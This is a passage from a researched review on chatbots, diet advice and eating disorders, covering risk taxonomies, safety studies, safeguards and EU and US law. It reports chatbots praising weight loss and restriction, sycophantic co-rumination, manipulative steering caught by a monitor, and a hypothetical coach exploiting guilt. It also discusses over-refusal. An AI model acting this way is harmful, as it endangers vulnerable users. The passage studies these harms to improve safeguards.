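Maxwell and Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who led Tessa's design, were both among the 15 experts whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed. From the interviews, Winecoff and Klyman developed a taxonomy of seven risks:

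| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Generalised diet and health advice | Giving a "healthy" weight range without knowing who is asking |
| Encouraging disordered behaviours | Giving practical help with a dangerous way of losing weight |
| Supporting the concealment of symptoms | Helping someone hide an illness from family or clinicians |
| Creating "thinspiration" | Producing images or text that make extreme thinness seem desirable |
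| Reinforcing negative self-beliefs and comparisons | Agreeing with a user that she is a failure |
| Promoting excessive focus on the body | Directing attention to the stomach in a relaxation exercise |
| Perpetuating narrow views of eating disorders | Implying that only thin, young, white women get them |

A filter for dangerous content might catch the dangerous diet or the request for help with concealment, but nothing in the relaxation exercise would trigger it. The first version of the MLCommons AI Safety benchmark, a set of standard tests for AI models, covered content that encouraged eating disorders, which it classed as self-harm, but explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image. A model could therefore have done well on it while giving the kind of advice Maxwell received.

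Other risks develop over many conversations. A chatbot that mirrors a user's mood may join her in what clinicians call co-rumination, going over the same negative thoughts instead of interrupting them, even though each reply might look sympathetic on its own. Sycophancy would make this more likely.

The taxonomy shows what to look for but not how often it happens, because Winecoff and Klyman did not systematically test any models. Some of the experts also knew little about AI and reasoned from social media instead. The experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful, so even specialists might not agree on how a chatbot should answer someone like Martin.

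### How often replies are unsafe

In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when a user mentions an eating disorder. They built 11,712 prompts by combining a context (what users reveal about themselves) with a request. In a neutral prompt, the user might say they want to eat well and ask what to have today. In a risky context, the user might mention anorexia, ask on behalf of a friend who is ill, or make a misleading claim about a doctor's approval. A risky request might be for a very restrictive meal plan.

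They gave the prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, small models that anyone can download. All three date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's leading assistants. A program that searched for certain words and phrases estimated how often each model refused completely:

| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral context, ordinary request | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Neutral context, risky request | 0% | 2% | 16% |
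| Risky context, ordinary request | 46% | 94% | 46% |
| Risky context, risky request | 70% | 83% | 97% |

Gemma refused almost all ordinary requests in a risky context, such as a person with anorexia asking whether she can eat butter. But it refused only 2% of risky requests when the user had not mentioned an illness. It seems to have reacted mainly to what users revealed about themselves, so it would have done little to protect people who did not know they were ill or did not say so.

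One of the paper's authors, a clinician who specialises in eating disorders, then judged the safety of 268 replies. For fully neutral prompts, the clinician rated 32% of Gemma's advice unsafe, 30% of Llama's and 4% of Qwen's. The paper's introduction gives an unsafe rate of 68.2% for risky contexts, but this covers only Qwen's replies when both the context and the request were risky. It represents 15 of 22 replies, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 84%. All 22 of Gemma's replies in the same condition were safe. Qwen did even worse when people in a risky context made an ordinary request, with 21 of 23 replies unsafe.

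The program that counted refusals classed 70% of Qwen's replies in the riskiest condition as complete refusals, yet all 22 that the clinician reviewed contained advice. The program may have misclassified warnings as refusals, or the clinician's sample may have been unusual, so the refusal rates are only approximate.

"Food noise" usually means persistent, unwanted thoughts about food. Pucci and colleagues use the term for language that might encourage such thoughts, and they found it in nearly every reply that gave advice. However, their keyword lists included common foods and cooking methods, so ordinary meal suggestions could count as food noise. Replies also contained more numbers and more restrictive language when a request mentioned calories. This is more worrying because someone already preoccupied with counting would get more numbers to track.

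In *Generative AI for eating disorders*, Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) had versions of GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral answer posts from eating disorder communities on Reddit. Clinicians reviewed 100 of the replies and found harmful content from every model, including a bias towards weight loss.

### The same question from different people

Wang and colleagues tested whether models detect vulnerability that users only imply. They took 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders, where users often hint at their illness through slang or worries about weight. They gave each question to Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6-27B, much newer models that anyone can download, first alone and then with 16 invented user profiles. Each profile included two of the following: race, gender and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. About 70% of the profiles also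 contained an explicit sign of an eating disorder.

Another AI model, Claude, rated every reply as low, medium or high on each of Winecoff and Klyman's seven risks. A reply got two points for each low rating, one for each medium and none for each high, and its safety score was its percentage of the maximum 14 points. A reply with five low ratings, one medium and one high would score 11/14, or 79%, which is about Gemma's average with profiles. A reply can therefore score fairly well and still have a serious fault.

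High-risk ratings were about twice as common when the models saw only the question. Adding a profile raised safety scores by six to eight points, and explicit signs of an eating disorder raised them by 10 to 14. The models could therefore answer the same question more safely, but they often needed the user to spell out the problem. They did best at not helping with concealment and worst at giving general advice and at not encouraging disordered behaviour. When profiles mentioned an eating disorder, the models gave more cautious advice but were more likely to leave stereotypes about the illness uncorrected.

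Scores differed most by body size. They were about 15 points higher for low-BMI users than for high-BMI users with Gemma and GLM, and about 25 points higher with Qwen. A 15-point gap is about two of the 14 points, the same as one risk going from low to high. Women got safer replies than men, and White users safer replies than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally below five points.

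The gap matters because people at higher weights can have severe restrictive eating disorders. In atypical anorexia, for example, a person has symptoms of anorexia without being visibly thin. Maxwell told Winecoff and Klyman that weight-loss advice can allow someone like her "to go undiagnosed and untreated for 19 years". Every question came from an eating disorder forum, so the high-BMI users needed caution as well. Some extra caution for low-BMI users is still reasonable, since being underweight is itself dangerous and the profiles also stated a goal BMI.

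Claude's ratings are a weak point in the study. One clinician checked its ratings for 30 questions and agreed with 74% of them. Claude rated the risk lower than the clinician in 18% of cases and higher in 7%, so the replies may be less safe than Claude rated them. The clinician also saw only replies to questions without user profiles, while Claude saw the profiles when it rated the other replies, so the check could not show whether a user's body size affected Claude's ratings.

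### Meal plans for teenagers

The experts Winecoff and Klyman interviewed were especially worried about children and adolescents, whose casual dieting can quickly turn into extreme restriction. In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026) cite a survey of 315 Bulgarian students aged 15 to 19. A quarter wanted to be thinner. About 31% looked online for information on healthy eating, including from ChatGPT, while only about 11% had asked a family doctor.

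Bilen and colleagues asked the free versions of five chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.1, Bing Chat and Perplexity) for three-day weight-loss plans for four invented 15-year-olds with overweight or obesity. The plans averaged 695 fewer calories a day than a dietitian's plans for the same teenagers, a difference of roughly a whole meal. Carbohydrates accounted for about two thirds of the missing calories. The chatbots' plans also had fewer grams of protein and fat than the dietitian's, although both made up a larger share of total calories than guidelines recommend.

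Part of the gap comes from the plans' different goals. The dietitian did not cut calories for the two teenagers with overweight but not obesity, because guidelines for that group recommend keeping weight steady or slowing its rise. The chatbots gave those teenagers the weight-loss plans they had asked for. But those requests may not explain the whole shortfall. In *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, Dobrowolski (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for meal plans with a set number of calories, and the plans still fell short by 284 to 546 calories a day.

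Neither study tested what happens when people follow the plans. Bilen and colleagues relied on a single dietitian, who prepared one day of meals for each profile, and researchers supplied the prompts. In Science News Explores' *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice*, public health researcher Rebecca Raeside says the young people she works with often combine AI advice with other sources. Her colleague Stephanie Partridge warns that teenagers on very low-calorie diets could be at higher risk of disordered eating. The plans are a reason to take that risk seriously, but they don't show that a chatbot has caused an eating disorder in anyone.

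### Ten days with a recovery chatbot

In Choi and colleagues' study, 26 women spent ten days using WellnessBot, a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to act as a mentor for people with eating disorders. It had each woman's goals, warning signs and coping strategies, which is far more information than a general assistant usually gets. It also sent her a message about her progress at nine each evening if she had not already been chatting.

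Many of the women valued the chatbot. They could talk about their illness without worrying about being judged, and some felt that it understood them better than their friends did. One woman with anorexia talked to her husband at the chatbot's suggestion, and he looked into hospital treatment and began reading the conversations with her. Of the 25 women who answered the final questions about their experience, 22 wanted to keep using such chatbots.

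The chat logs also contained replies that the researchers considered harmful. WellnessBot congratulated one woman on weighing less than the day before. It told another that everything she had eaten that morning was rich in nutrients "except for the cookie", and it praised restricted eating. None of the women questioned these replies or reported any harm from the chatbot, even though the researchers had warned them that it could give bad advice. Many trusted it because they thought an AI system that learned from so much data must be reliable.

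The study had no comparison group and lasted only ten days, so it can't show whether the women's eating got better or worse. It does show why satisfaction is a poor measure of safety. A company that relied on complaints to find its chatbot's mistakes would have found none of these. Some patients trust a chatbot even when a professional disagrees with it. Stephanie Kile, a dietitian at an eating disorder treatment programme, told Science News Explores that patients might say they believe her but "side with the chatbot".

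Other generative chatbots may do better. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* describes Therabot, which more than 70 specialists helped refine. In a randomised trial, people who used it for four weeks had a larger reduction in eating disorder symptoms than people on a waiting list, and the difference remained at the eight-week follow-up.

### Recognising an illness but missing it in a request

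Leading models can be very good at recognising eating disorders. *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.4 a written case, or vignette, about someone with a restrictive eating disorder. The researchers varied the person's weight, repeated the prompts 20 times, and compared the answers with clinicians' published responses:

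| | ChatGPT-5.4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| **Identified a definite or possible eating disorder** | | |
| Low weight | 100% | 47% |
| Average weight | 100% | 21% |
| Higher weight | 90% | 16% |
| **Recommended specialist treatment** | | |
| Low weight | 100% | 35% |
| Average weight | 100% | 19% |
| Higher weight | 100% | 17% |

ChatGPT also identified binge eating disorder in a second vignette every time, compared with 59% of members of the public. Gemini-3 and Claude-4.5 gave similar results. An assistant that recommends specialist treatment could greatly help someone at a higher weight whose doctor has missed the illness.

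Repeating one case 20 times shows that a model is consistent, but it doesn't show that the model would recognise 20 different patients. Both vignettes also described people who were ill, so a model that diagnosed an eating disorder in everyone would have scored perfectly. The researchers found little sign of bias, but Wang and colleagues cite another vignette study in which demographic details alone changed AI models' diagnoses of anorexia.

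A vignette describes a person's symptoms and asks what is wrong, whereas a dieter usually leaves out the symptoms and asks for a plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of people who ask a chatbot about dieting have an eating disorder. If people who are ill are *r* times as likely as others to write a particular message, the probability that its writer is ill is:

0.05*r* / (0.05*r* + 0.95)

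- A request for a light dinner might have an *r* of 1.5, which gives a probability of 7%.
- A request that mentions guilt after eating might have an *r* of 10, which gives 34%.
- A full description of symptoms might have an *r* of 400, which gives 95%.

The same model could therefore detect the illness in the last message and reasonably classify the first as coming from someone who was well. That classification would be right about 93% of the time, but it would be wrong for Ines, and the model would suggest a light dinner to her.

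Missing information can't explain every failure, though. The forum questions contained signs of illness, and WellnessBot had information that its users had eating disorders. The form of the request probably matters too. A model asked for a diagnosis will look for an illness, but if asked for a meal plan, it will try to produce a good one. Winecoff and Klyman's experts said that AI systems tend to "just answer the question". If a patient asks why she needs so many calories, a clinician might instead talk about her uncertainty over how to nourish herself.

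Differences between models may also explain some of the contrast. The vignette study used leading commercial assistants, while Wang and colleagues used models that anyone can download. Neither study gave the same model both a vignette and an ordinary request from the same imagined person, which would be the most direct test of the explanation.

### Why refusing every diet question is a poor remedy

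If a model can't identify users with eating disorders, its makers could have it refuse to discuss dieting with anyone. With the numbers above, this would turn away 95 people without an eating disorder for every five with one. Some of the 95 would benefit from eating less, as Martin does, and others would have diabetes and need to know what to eat. Wang and colleagues add that blanket refusals could make ordinary concerns about food seem like signs of illness.

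Refusal might not protect the other five either. If a woman with anorexia asks whether she can eat butter, she may need someone to tell her that she can. She could take a refusal as a sign that butter is as dangerous as she fears. The clinician in Pucci and colleagues' study rated every complete refusal as safe, but was judging the reply, not what the user would do next. Pucci and colleagues also report that clinicians want replies to balance safety with empathy.

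Removing too much content has already caused some problems on social media. Winecoff and Klyman describe research in which content moderation removed people's posts about their recovery, and those people lost some of their sense of community. When Instagram restricted searches for certain pro-eating-disorder tags, users invented new spellings, and those who adopted them became more involved with the harmful material. If a chatbot turns people away, they might similarly go to a forum that gives them the answer they want.

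Models can also give safer answers without refusing. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the models refused only 0.04% of the time, yet GLM's average safety score with profiles was 83%. To get a low-risk rating, a reply had to engage with the request while avoiding the harm. A chatbot could tell the woman that she can eat butter without mentioning its calories.

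## Which safeguards have been proposed and tested

An automated coach that answers diet questions carefully still needs safeguards. Some apply before a user has a goal, others while the coach is trying to persuade them, and a few only after something has gone wrong. Researchers have mostly tested safeguards that fit into a single session.

### Screening before a weight goal

Dana's coach set a target of losing half a kilo a week without asking about her health, and it would have done the same for Ines. With screening, the coach would first ask about age, height, weight and past eating problems. If the answers raised concern, it would help the person eat regular meals instead of setting a calorie deficit.

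Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 new users have an eating disorder, and that the screening questions flag 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. The coach then flags 40 people who are ill and 95 who are not, and misses ten who are ill. Since most flagged users are well, the coach shouldn't tell them they are ill or lock them out. Withholding a calorie deficit until they have talked to someone would impose less on them. The ten it misses, including people who hid their illness, still get the weight goal, so screening can't be the only protection.

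Studies that screen out people with eating disorders, as Tessa's did, can't show what the screening prevented. None of the trials discussed so far compared a coach that screens with one that doesn't.

A second check can examine each message before the user sees it. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise app whose chatbot, Beebo, has filters for five kinds of harm. One covers body image and eating disorders, and another covers motivation based on guilt or low self-worth. If a filter flags a draft as harmful, the model rewrites it.

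The team tested the filters on 100 examples written by ten outside researchers. The filters caught 96% of the harmful replies, but 22% of the replies they flagged had been labeled "safe". They caught every harmful reply about body image, though there were only about ten. On review, the team decided that seven of the "safe" labels were wrong, so people had missed harm too. After the replies were rewritten, the filters classed almost none of them as harmful, but this is weak evidence because the team used the same filters to check the result.

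### Stating the aim and the tactics

Disclosure is a safeguard against hidden influence. At sign-up, the coach could tell users who pays for it, how it measures success and which persuasive appeals it uses. It could also label individual messages, for example with "this reminder compares you with other users".

Labels alone may not protect people from a chatbot's manipulation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of people noticed that a chatbot was steering them, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce its influence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether warnings work better when they appear at the moment of manipulation.

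In one experiment, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten set points, the chatbot tried to steer them by flattering them, favouring a brand, claiming human memories, introducing topics they hadn't raised or giving harmful advice, such as encouraging them to indulge in high-calorie food because they were on holiday. A separate program monitored the conversation. In two of the five groups, when the program detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and a warning prompted the person to reconsider.

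| Group (30 people in each) | Steered choices that people followed |
|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing plus a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning did significantly better than no protection. At one point the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its neighbour. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13% of the group with dismissable warnings. The researchers had predicted that the compulsory reply would work best, but it didn't, although the two kinds of warning did not differ significantly.

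The warnings changed what people chose without making them report more manipulation. Across all the groups, 80% of people never used the button for flagging a manipulative message. Perhaps people who saw the warnings thought there was no need to flag a message that already had one. The detector also raised about four alarms per person where the script contained no manipulation, which may have made some people warier of everything. A dieter who reacted this way might ignore good advice too.

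Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a more detailed disclosure on 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some participants saw disclosures that named the chatbot's tactics, highlighted its manipulative wording and explained its aim. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards that aim than those of people who saw no disclosures. The study measured beliefs, so the result doesn't show what people would have gone on to do.

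Smith and colleagues also cite earlier research in which disclosure backfired. Some people gave biased advice too much weight after learning of the bias, and others felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. In a pilot, the 12 participants found a permanent panel of detected tactics overwhelming and rarely used it, but they read short tags under the messages. A tag under tonight's reminder would probably help Dana more than a page of terms.

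Neither experiment was mainly about diet, and neither tested months of use. Users might come to ignore a nightly warning, just as they can a nightly prompt. A company has little reason to supply warnings about its own product, and an independent monitor would have to read private conversations about food and health. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose an openly available model partly so that a later version could run on the user's own device.

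### Letting users ban a tactic

Dana could forbid guilt on a settings page, so the coach couldn't start using it after she had consented to other tactics. The makers of a scripted coach would tag each message and drop the forbidden ones. In a coach built on an LLM, filters like Bloom's could check the messages.

In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) similarly recommend that commercial systems disclose their persuasive aims, obtain meaningful consent to personalised persuasion and offer an accessible way to decline. In their experiment with 576 people, talking to an animated character, such as a beluga whale, led to more environmentally friendly choices in a shopping task than typing to a chatbot did. They say they did not test the safeguards.

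The nearest evidence is an experiment cited by Golbus and colleagues, in which people liked choosing between supportive and controlling wording, but it concerns only preference. A proper test would check whether users find the settings, whether the coach follows them and whether users are better off. Some users will turn off a tactic that was helping them. If Martin turns off comparisons and logs less, the coach's makers will see a worse score, but he may have decided that the comparisons weren't worth it.

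### Drawing out a person's own reasons

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people find and strengthen their own reasons for change. William Miller first described it in 1983 after working with people who had alcohol problems, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. *Supporting and Non-Stigmatizing Communication in the Process of Weight Change* explains that it is particularly useful for people who are reluctant or ambivalent. That includes people who want to diet but also dread it.

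*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (2026) sets out four stages in which the counsellor builds trust, agrees on a direction with the client, draws out the client's reasons for changing and only then helps make a plan. Throughout, the counsellor listens for "change talk", such as "I'd like to have more energy", and "sustain talk", such as "diets never work for me". The counsellor encourages change talk with questions and reflections, which restate what the client has said, and doesn't argue with sustain talk.

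Suppose Dana says that she ought to eat better but is exhausted by evening. Her current coach would send quick recipes. A motivational interviewer might say, "You want this to change, and by seven o'clock you have nothing left," and then ask what she would do with more energy. If she says she would go swimming again, she has given a reason to change that her target of losing half a kilo a week didn't include. The conversation may also turn to why she is so tired, which is perhaps a question for a doctor.

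The method therefore addresses both pressure that crowds out a person's own motives and goals that don't match what the person wanted. It is still persuasion, because the counsellor chooses which remarks to encourage. If Ines says she wants badly to be thinner, a coach that treats this as change talk will help her find more reasons to restrict her eating. The method makes a goal feel more like the user's own whether or not it is good for her, so screening has to come first.

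Keeping an LLM to the method takes some work. mivision's *AI not ready to coach health future* (2025) describes a Flinders University test in which ChatGPT eventually began giving long stretches of instructions, with bulleted lists of suggestions. A coach called Aimi tries to prevent this by identifying the stage of the conversation and choosing a suitable strategy before writing each reply.

One study compared Aimi with a newly trained human coach and a scripted chatbot by having 18 people try all three while pretending to be inactive. Change talk made up a median of 91% of the relevant remarks with Aimi, 73% with the human and 67% with the scripted chatbot. One expert did all the rating. Twelve of the 18 participants already met activity guidelines in real life, so a large part of the change talk was acted.

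### Changed attitudes and changed behaviour

Meyer and Elsweiler (2025), in *LLM-based conversational agents for behaviour change support*, tested a GPT-4 chatbot called MIcha in a randomised controlled trial. Short conversations increased people's readiness to change, and motivational interviewing principles reduced potential harms. Readiness is an attitude that can come before action but does not always lead to it.

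*You tell me* (Meyer and Elsweiler, 2024) appears to describe the same study. German speakers had 12-turn conversations about healthier eating, procrastination or sustainable living, with fewer than a third about eating. One version of GPT-4 received instructions based on motivational interviewing, while the other received only the conversation so far. Participants rated their readiness on an 11-point scale just before and after the conversation. If this was the MIcha trial, both groups talked to a chatbot, so the rise in readiness could partly reflect a few minutes of thinking about the problem, or a wish to please the researchers.

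Participants also marked each reply as helpful, unhelpful or harmful. These ratings would miss the kind of harm that the women using WellnessBot did not notice. Some people disliked getting no advice, and one answered "You tell me" when the chatbot asked them to state the next step.

Bloom's trial measured behaviour. For four weeks, 26 people used the full app and 28 used a version without the LLM. Both versions had weekly plans, activity tracking, notifications and a picture of a garden that grew as people exercised. Users of the full app reported stronger beliefs that their activity was good for them, more enjoyment of exercise and more kindness towards themselves when they missed a goal. Jörke and colleagues did not run significance tests on these survey answers because they had asked so many questions.

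Data from people's watches, however, showed no clear advantage for Beebo's users. Activity rose in both groups, and the share of people who met the guideline of 150 minutes a week doubled. Participants in both groups gave much of the credit to the plans, the garden and the notifications. Beebo's users nevertheless spent more than five times as long in the app as the other group.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Jörke and colleagues say that detecting one would have required hundreds of participants. They suggest that better attitudes may help people stay active long term. This is reasonable, since people who enjoy walking have more reason to keep doing it, but a four-week trial is too short to test the idea.

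The best evidence of changed behaviour comes from a larger trial in Hong Kong. *Motivational interviewing chatbot improves lifestyle in primary healthcare settings* (2026) reports on 627 adults aged 45 to 75 who had, or were at risk of, high blood pressure or diabetes. Researchers randomly assigned them to usual care alone or to usual care plus 12 weeks with an automated chatbot. Compared with usual care, the chatbot group gained 576 MET-minutes (time multiplied by intensity) of activity a week, equivalent to about 144 minutes of moderate exercise. They also ate 0.27 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day, or roughly two a week. The effects lasted to a nine-month follow-up.

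Activity improved substantially and diet improved slightly. However, the analysis covered only 460 of the 627 people, and everyone knew which group they were in, which could have biased any answers they gave about their own habits. The comparison with usual care also can't show whether the gains came from motivational interviewing or from 12 weeks of regular contact.

### Measuring distress and deciding when to stop

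To apply a distress penalty, the coach has to measure Dana's distress by asking her about it. Once a week, it might ask how much she has worried about food, on a scale from 0 to 10, and record the answer with her weight and log entries.

Some trials already track participants' emotional state. Li and colleagues measured emotional well-being alongside diet in their nutrition trial, and Bloom's participants could report their mood every day. The Hong Kong trial reported no serious adverse events, which is reassuring about emergencies, but that measure would miss someone who had begun to dread meals. Measuring distress protects users only if the coach acts on it, and none of these trials compared a coach that responds to rising distress with one that doesn't.

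A stopping rule sets out what the coach must do and when. It might remove the calorie deficit if a user's weight falls below a healthy range, pause prompts if worries about food increase, or end the programme once the user reaches a sensible goal. The last of these counters the provider's interest in endless use. The rule must be fixed in advance because a company that profits from a user who logs every day has an incentive to keep delaying.

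Setting the threshold is difficult. Suppose the chance of a bad week is one in ten for a user who is coping well and six in ten for a user the coach is harming. Suppose also, as a simplification, that each week is independent of the last.

| Rule, applied over ten weeks | Stops a user who is coping | Stops a user who is being harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after one bad week | 65% | More than 99% |
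| Stop after two bad weeks in a row | 8% | 95% |

The stricter condition avoids most false alarms but takes longer to trigger. By the end of week three, it has stopped the coaching for only half of the users being harmed. A sensible coach might ease off after one bad week and stop after two. It would also treat missing answers as a warning, since people who feel worst may be the first to stop replying.

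The second HeartSteps trial used a related rule that reduced prompts as they lost their effect. But this rule could miss growing distress, because Ines might respond to every message while getting steadily worse.

### Handing over to a person

A coach that goes silent when a stopping rule takes effect could leave someone alone with the problem. Referral addresses this, and it also covers questions that no chatbot should settle, such as whether Dana's tiredness has a medical cause. A diet coach could offer a named service and a short summary for Dana to read, edit and send. For someone who is ashamed, this is much easier than calling a phone number at the bottom of a message.

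*Feasibility of the “LvL UP” trial* describes a pilot that came close to this. Some people who had not responded to a lifestyle app moved on to three weekly sessions of 30 to 40 minutes with human coaches over WhatsApp. Both coaches had backgrounds in psychology and training in motivational interviewing. The pilot offered coaching in response to a lack of progress rather than distress, so a user like Ines, who does everything the app asks, would not have qualified.

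Bloom's filters also favour replies that direct people to professional help when they show signs of an eating disorder. A referral offers little protection if users don't make an appointment or face a long waiting list. Companies that promise human help also have to pay to provide it.

### What designers know and what they report

Calvaresi, Carli and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical and legal considerations for nutrition virtual coaches*, identified 21 ethical and ten legal challenges for automated nutrition coaches and discussed ways to reduce them. To find the ethical challenges, they asked what the technology is meant to produce, who is involved and what each party wants, whose interests it could threaten, and which of those risks the designers are responsible for. They then added problems from research on systems that recommend food.

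For Dana's coach, the question about interests would cover the subscription company as well as Dana, and the question about threats should cover Ines. Calvaresi and colleagues also discuss separately the parts of a coach that inform, recommend, persuade and argue. A recommendation might suit Dana's taste but conflict with her health, even if the coach presents it honestly.

Calvaresi and colleagues defend nutrition coaches as educational nudges. Someone who chooses an app openly about health presumably wants to be healthy, and the coach should persuade mainly through information and argument. This defence works for Martin but is weaker for Ines, whose choice of app may be a symptom. They also want coaches to promote sustainable eating, which is a worthy aim, but Dana may not share it. If her coach suggests lentils for the climate's sake, it should tell her that this is the reason.

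*Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies of LLM agents for preventing or managing conditions such as diabetes, heart disease and obesity. Only 16 (42%) fully reported their safety or oversight mechanisms, and 13 (34%) fully reported the instructions they gave the model. Half of the studies were technical evaluations rather than assessments involving users, patients or experts. Results on behaviour or physical health were sparse and came mostly from short or small studies.

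The 42% measures reporting, so some of the other agents may have had good protections that their makers did not describe. A full description also doesn't prove that a protection works. But without the instructions, an outsider can't tell whether the makers told a coach to use guilt, told it not to, or never thought about it.

### One harmful coach under European law

Suppose a company sells Ines's coach in Germany and the United States as a weight management app. The coach learns that making her feel guilty gets her to log her meals and keep to her calorie deficit. No single message would alarm a reviewer, but over eight months she loses nine kilos that she could not safely lose.

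Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, subject to the same harm condition. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

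| What the ban on manipulation requires | Ines's coach |
|---|---|
| A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguable. She can see the guilt, but not that the coach chose it because it works on her |
| An impaired decision that she would not otherwise have made | Hard to prove, because she was restricting her food before she had the app |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Probably met if the weight loss makes her ill |

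The Act recognises that harm can build up over time, so the company could not defend itself by saying the harm was gradual. The Act also does not require the company to have intended the harm. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the bans give a similar example of a well-being chatbot that exploits people's vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise dangerously. Causation is the weak point in Ines's case, because she would have to show what she would have done without the coach, and the company holds most of the records.

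The ban on exploiting vulnerability might suit Ines's case better. A lasting eating disorder could count as a disability, though low self-esteem alone probably would not, and a teenager could rely on age. But the ban applies only if the coach exploits the vulnerability. If it gives everyone the same target and messages, it harms Ines without singling her out. A coach that has learned from her responses that guilt works on her is much closer to breaking the ban. A company could therefore lower its legal risk by knowing less about its users, which would also leave it less able to protect them.

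Since August 2026 the Act has also required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Ines already knew her coach was an AI, and the rule doesn't require it to tell her which tactics it uses.

### The same coach under American law

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what the company claims it does. Federal law excludes software from the definition if it is intended for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives examples in its guidance on general wellness products, revised in January 2026. Under that guidance, helping people manage their weight is general wellness, but treating obesity or anorexia is not.

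Ines's coach counts as wellness software, so its makers would not need to show the FDA that it is safe or effective. The harm builds up without changing what the product is for. Congress let the FDA bring some kinds of excluded health software back under its oversight if they are likely to have serious consequences, but not wellness software. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair practices. It could more easily pursue a false claim that most users reach their goal than a series of sincere-sounding reminders.

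The American line may also discourage screening. A coach that tells Ines she seems to have an eating disorder starts to look like a diagnostic tool, and so like a medical device. A cautious lawyer might advise the company not to ask about eating disorders. The coach could probably avoid the problem by refusing to set a calorie deficit without naming an illness, but a rule that makes it safer for the company to stay silent is badly designed for this case.

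European medical device law also applies to products based on their intended purpose. The bans in the AI Act apply regardless of intended purpose, so they could cover a general assistant that nobody built for dieting. They are broader than the American rules for wellness products in this respect, but they apply only to serious harm traceable to the system.

### The case against heavier rules

One possible safeguard is to treat every diet coach as a medical device and require approval before sale, but a two-year wait for approval would deprive people like Martin of a real benefit. The randomised trials of calorie trackers found no harm on average, and the Hong Kong trial suggests that a cheap chatbot can get middle-aged people with health risks to move more. Calvaresi and colleagues suggest that strict medical requirements and the burden of proving compliance with ethical principles may help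 explain why so few persuasive health systems have got beyond the prototype stage.

Stricter rules could also leave dieters with something worse if they make purpose-built coaches expensive or drive them off the market. Dieters might then turn to a general assistant, which may have no screening questions, food diary or stopping rule. Approval also works best for products that stay the same, and a coach built on an LLM can change whenever its makers replace the model, much as Tessa changed after its trial.

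Regulators might also require the wrong safeguard. The AI Watchdog researchers expected that requiring users to write a reply would protect them best, and many regulators would probably have guessed the same. A law based on that guess would have made every user type an answer to every warning, with no demonstrated benefit.

These arguments are strong against requiring approval for every coach and against detailed design rules, but weaker against a duty to ask about eating problems before setting a weight goal, record distress as well as weight, and publish what happens to users who stop. Such a duty would also have drawbacks, including the collection of sensitive data, and would burden small developers most. But Ines's decline would show up only in records kept over many months, and the company that holds those records currently has little reason to check them.
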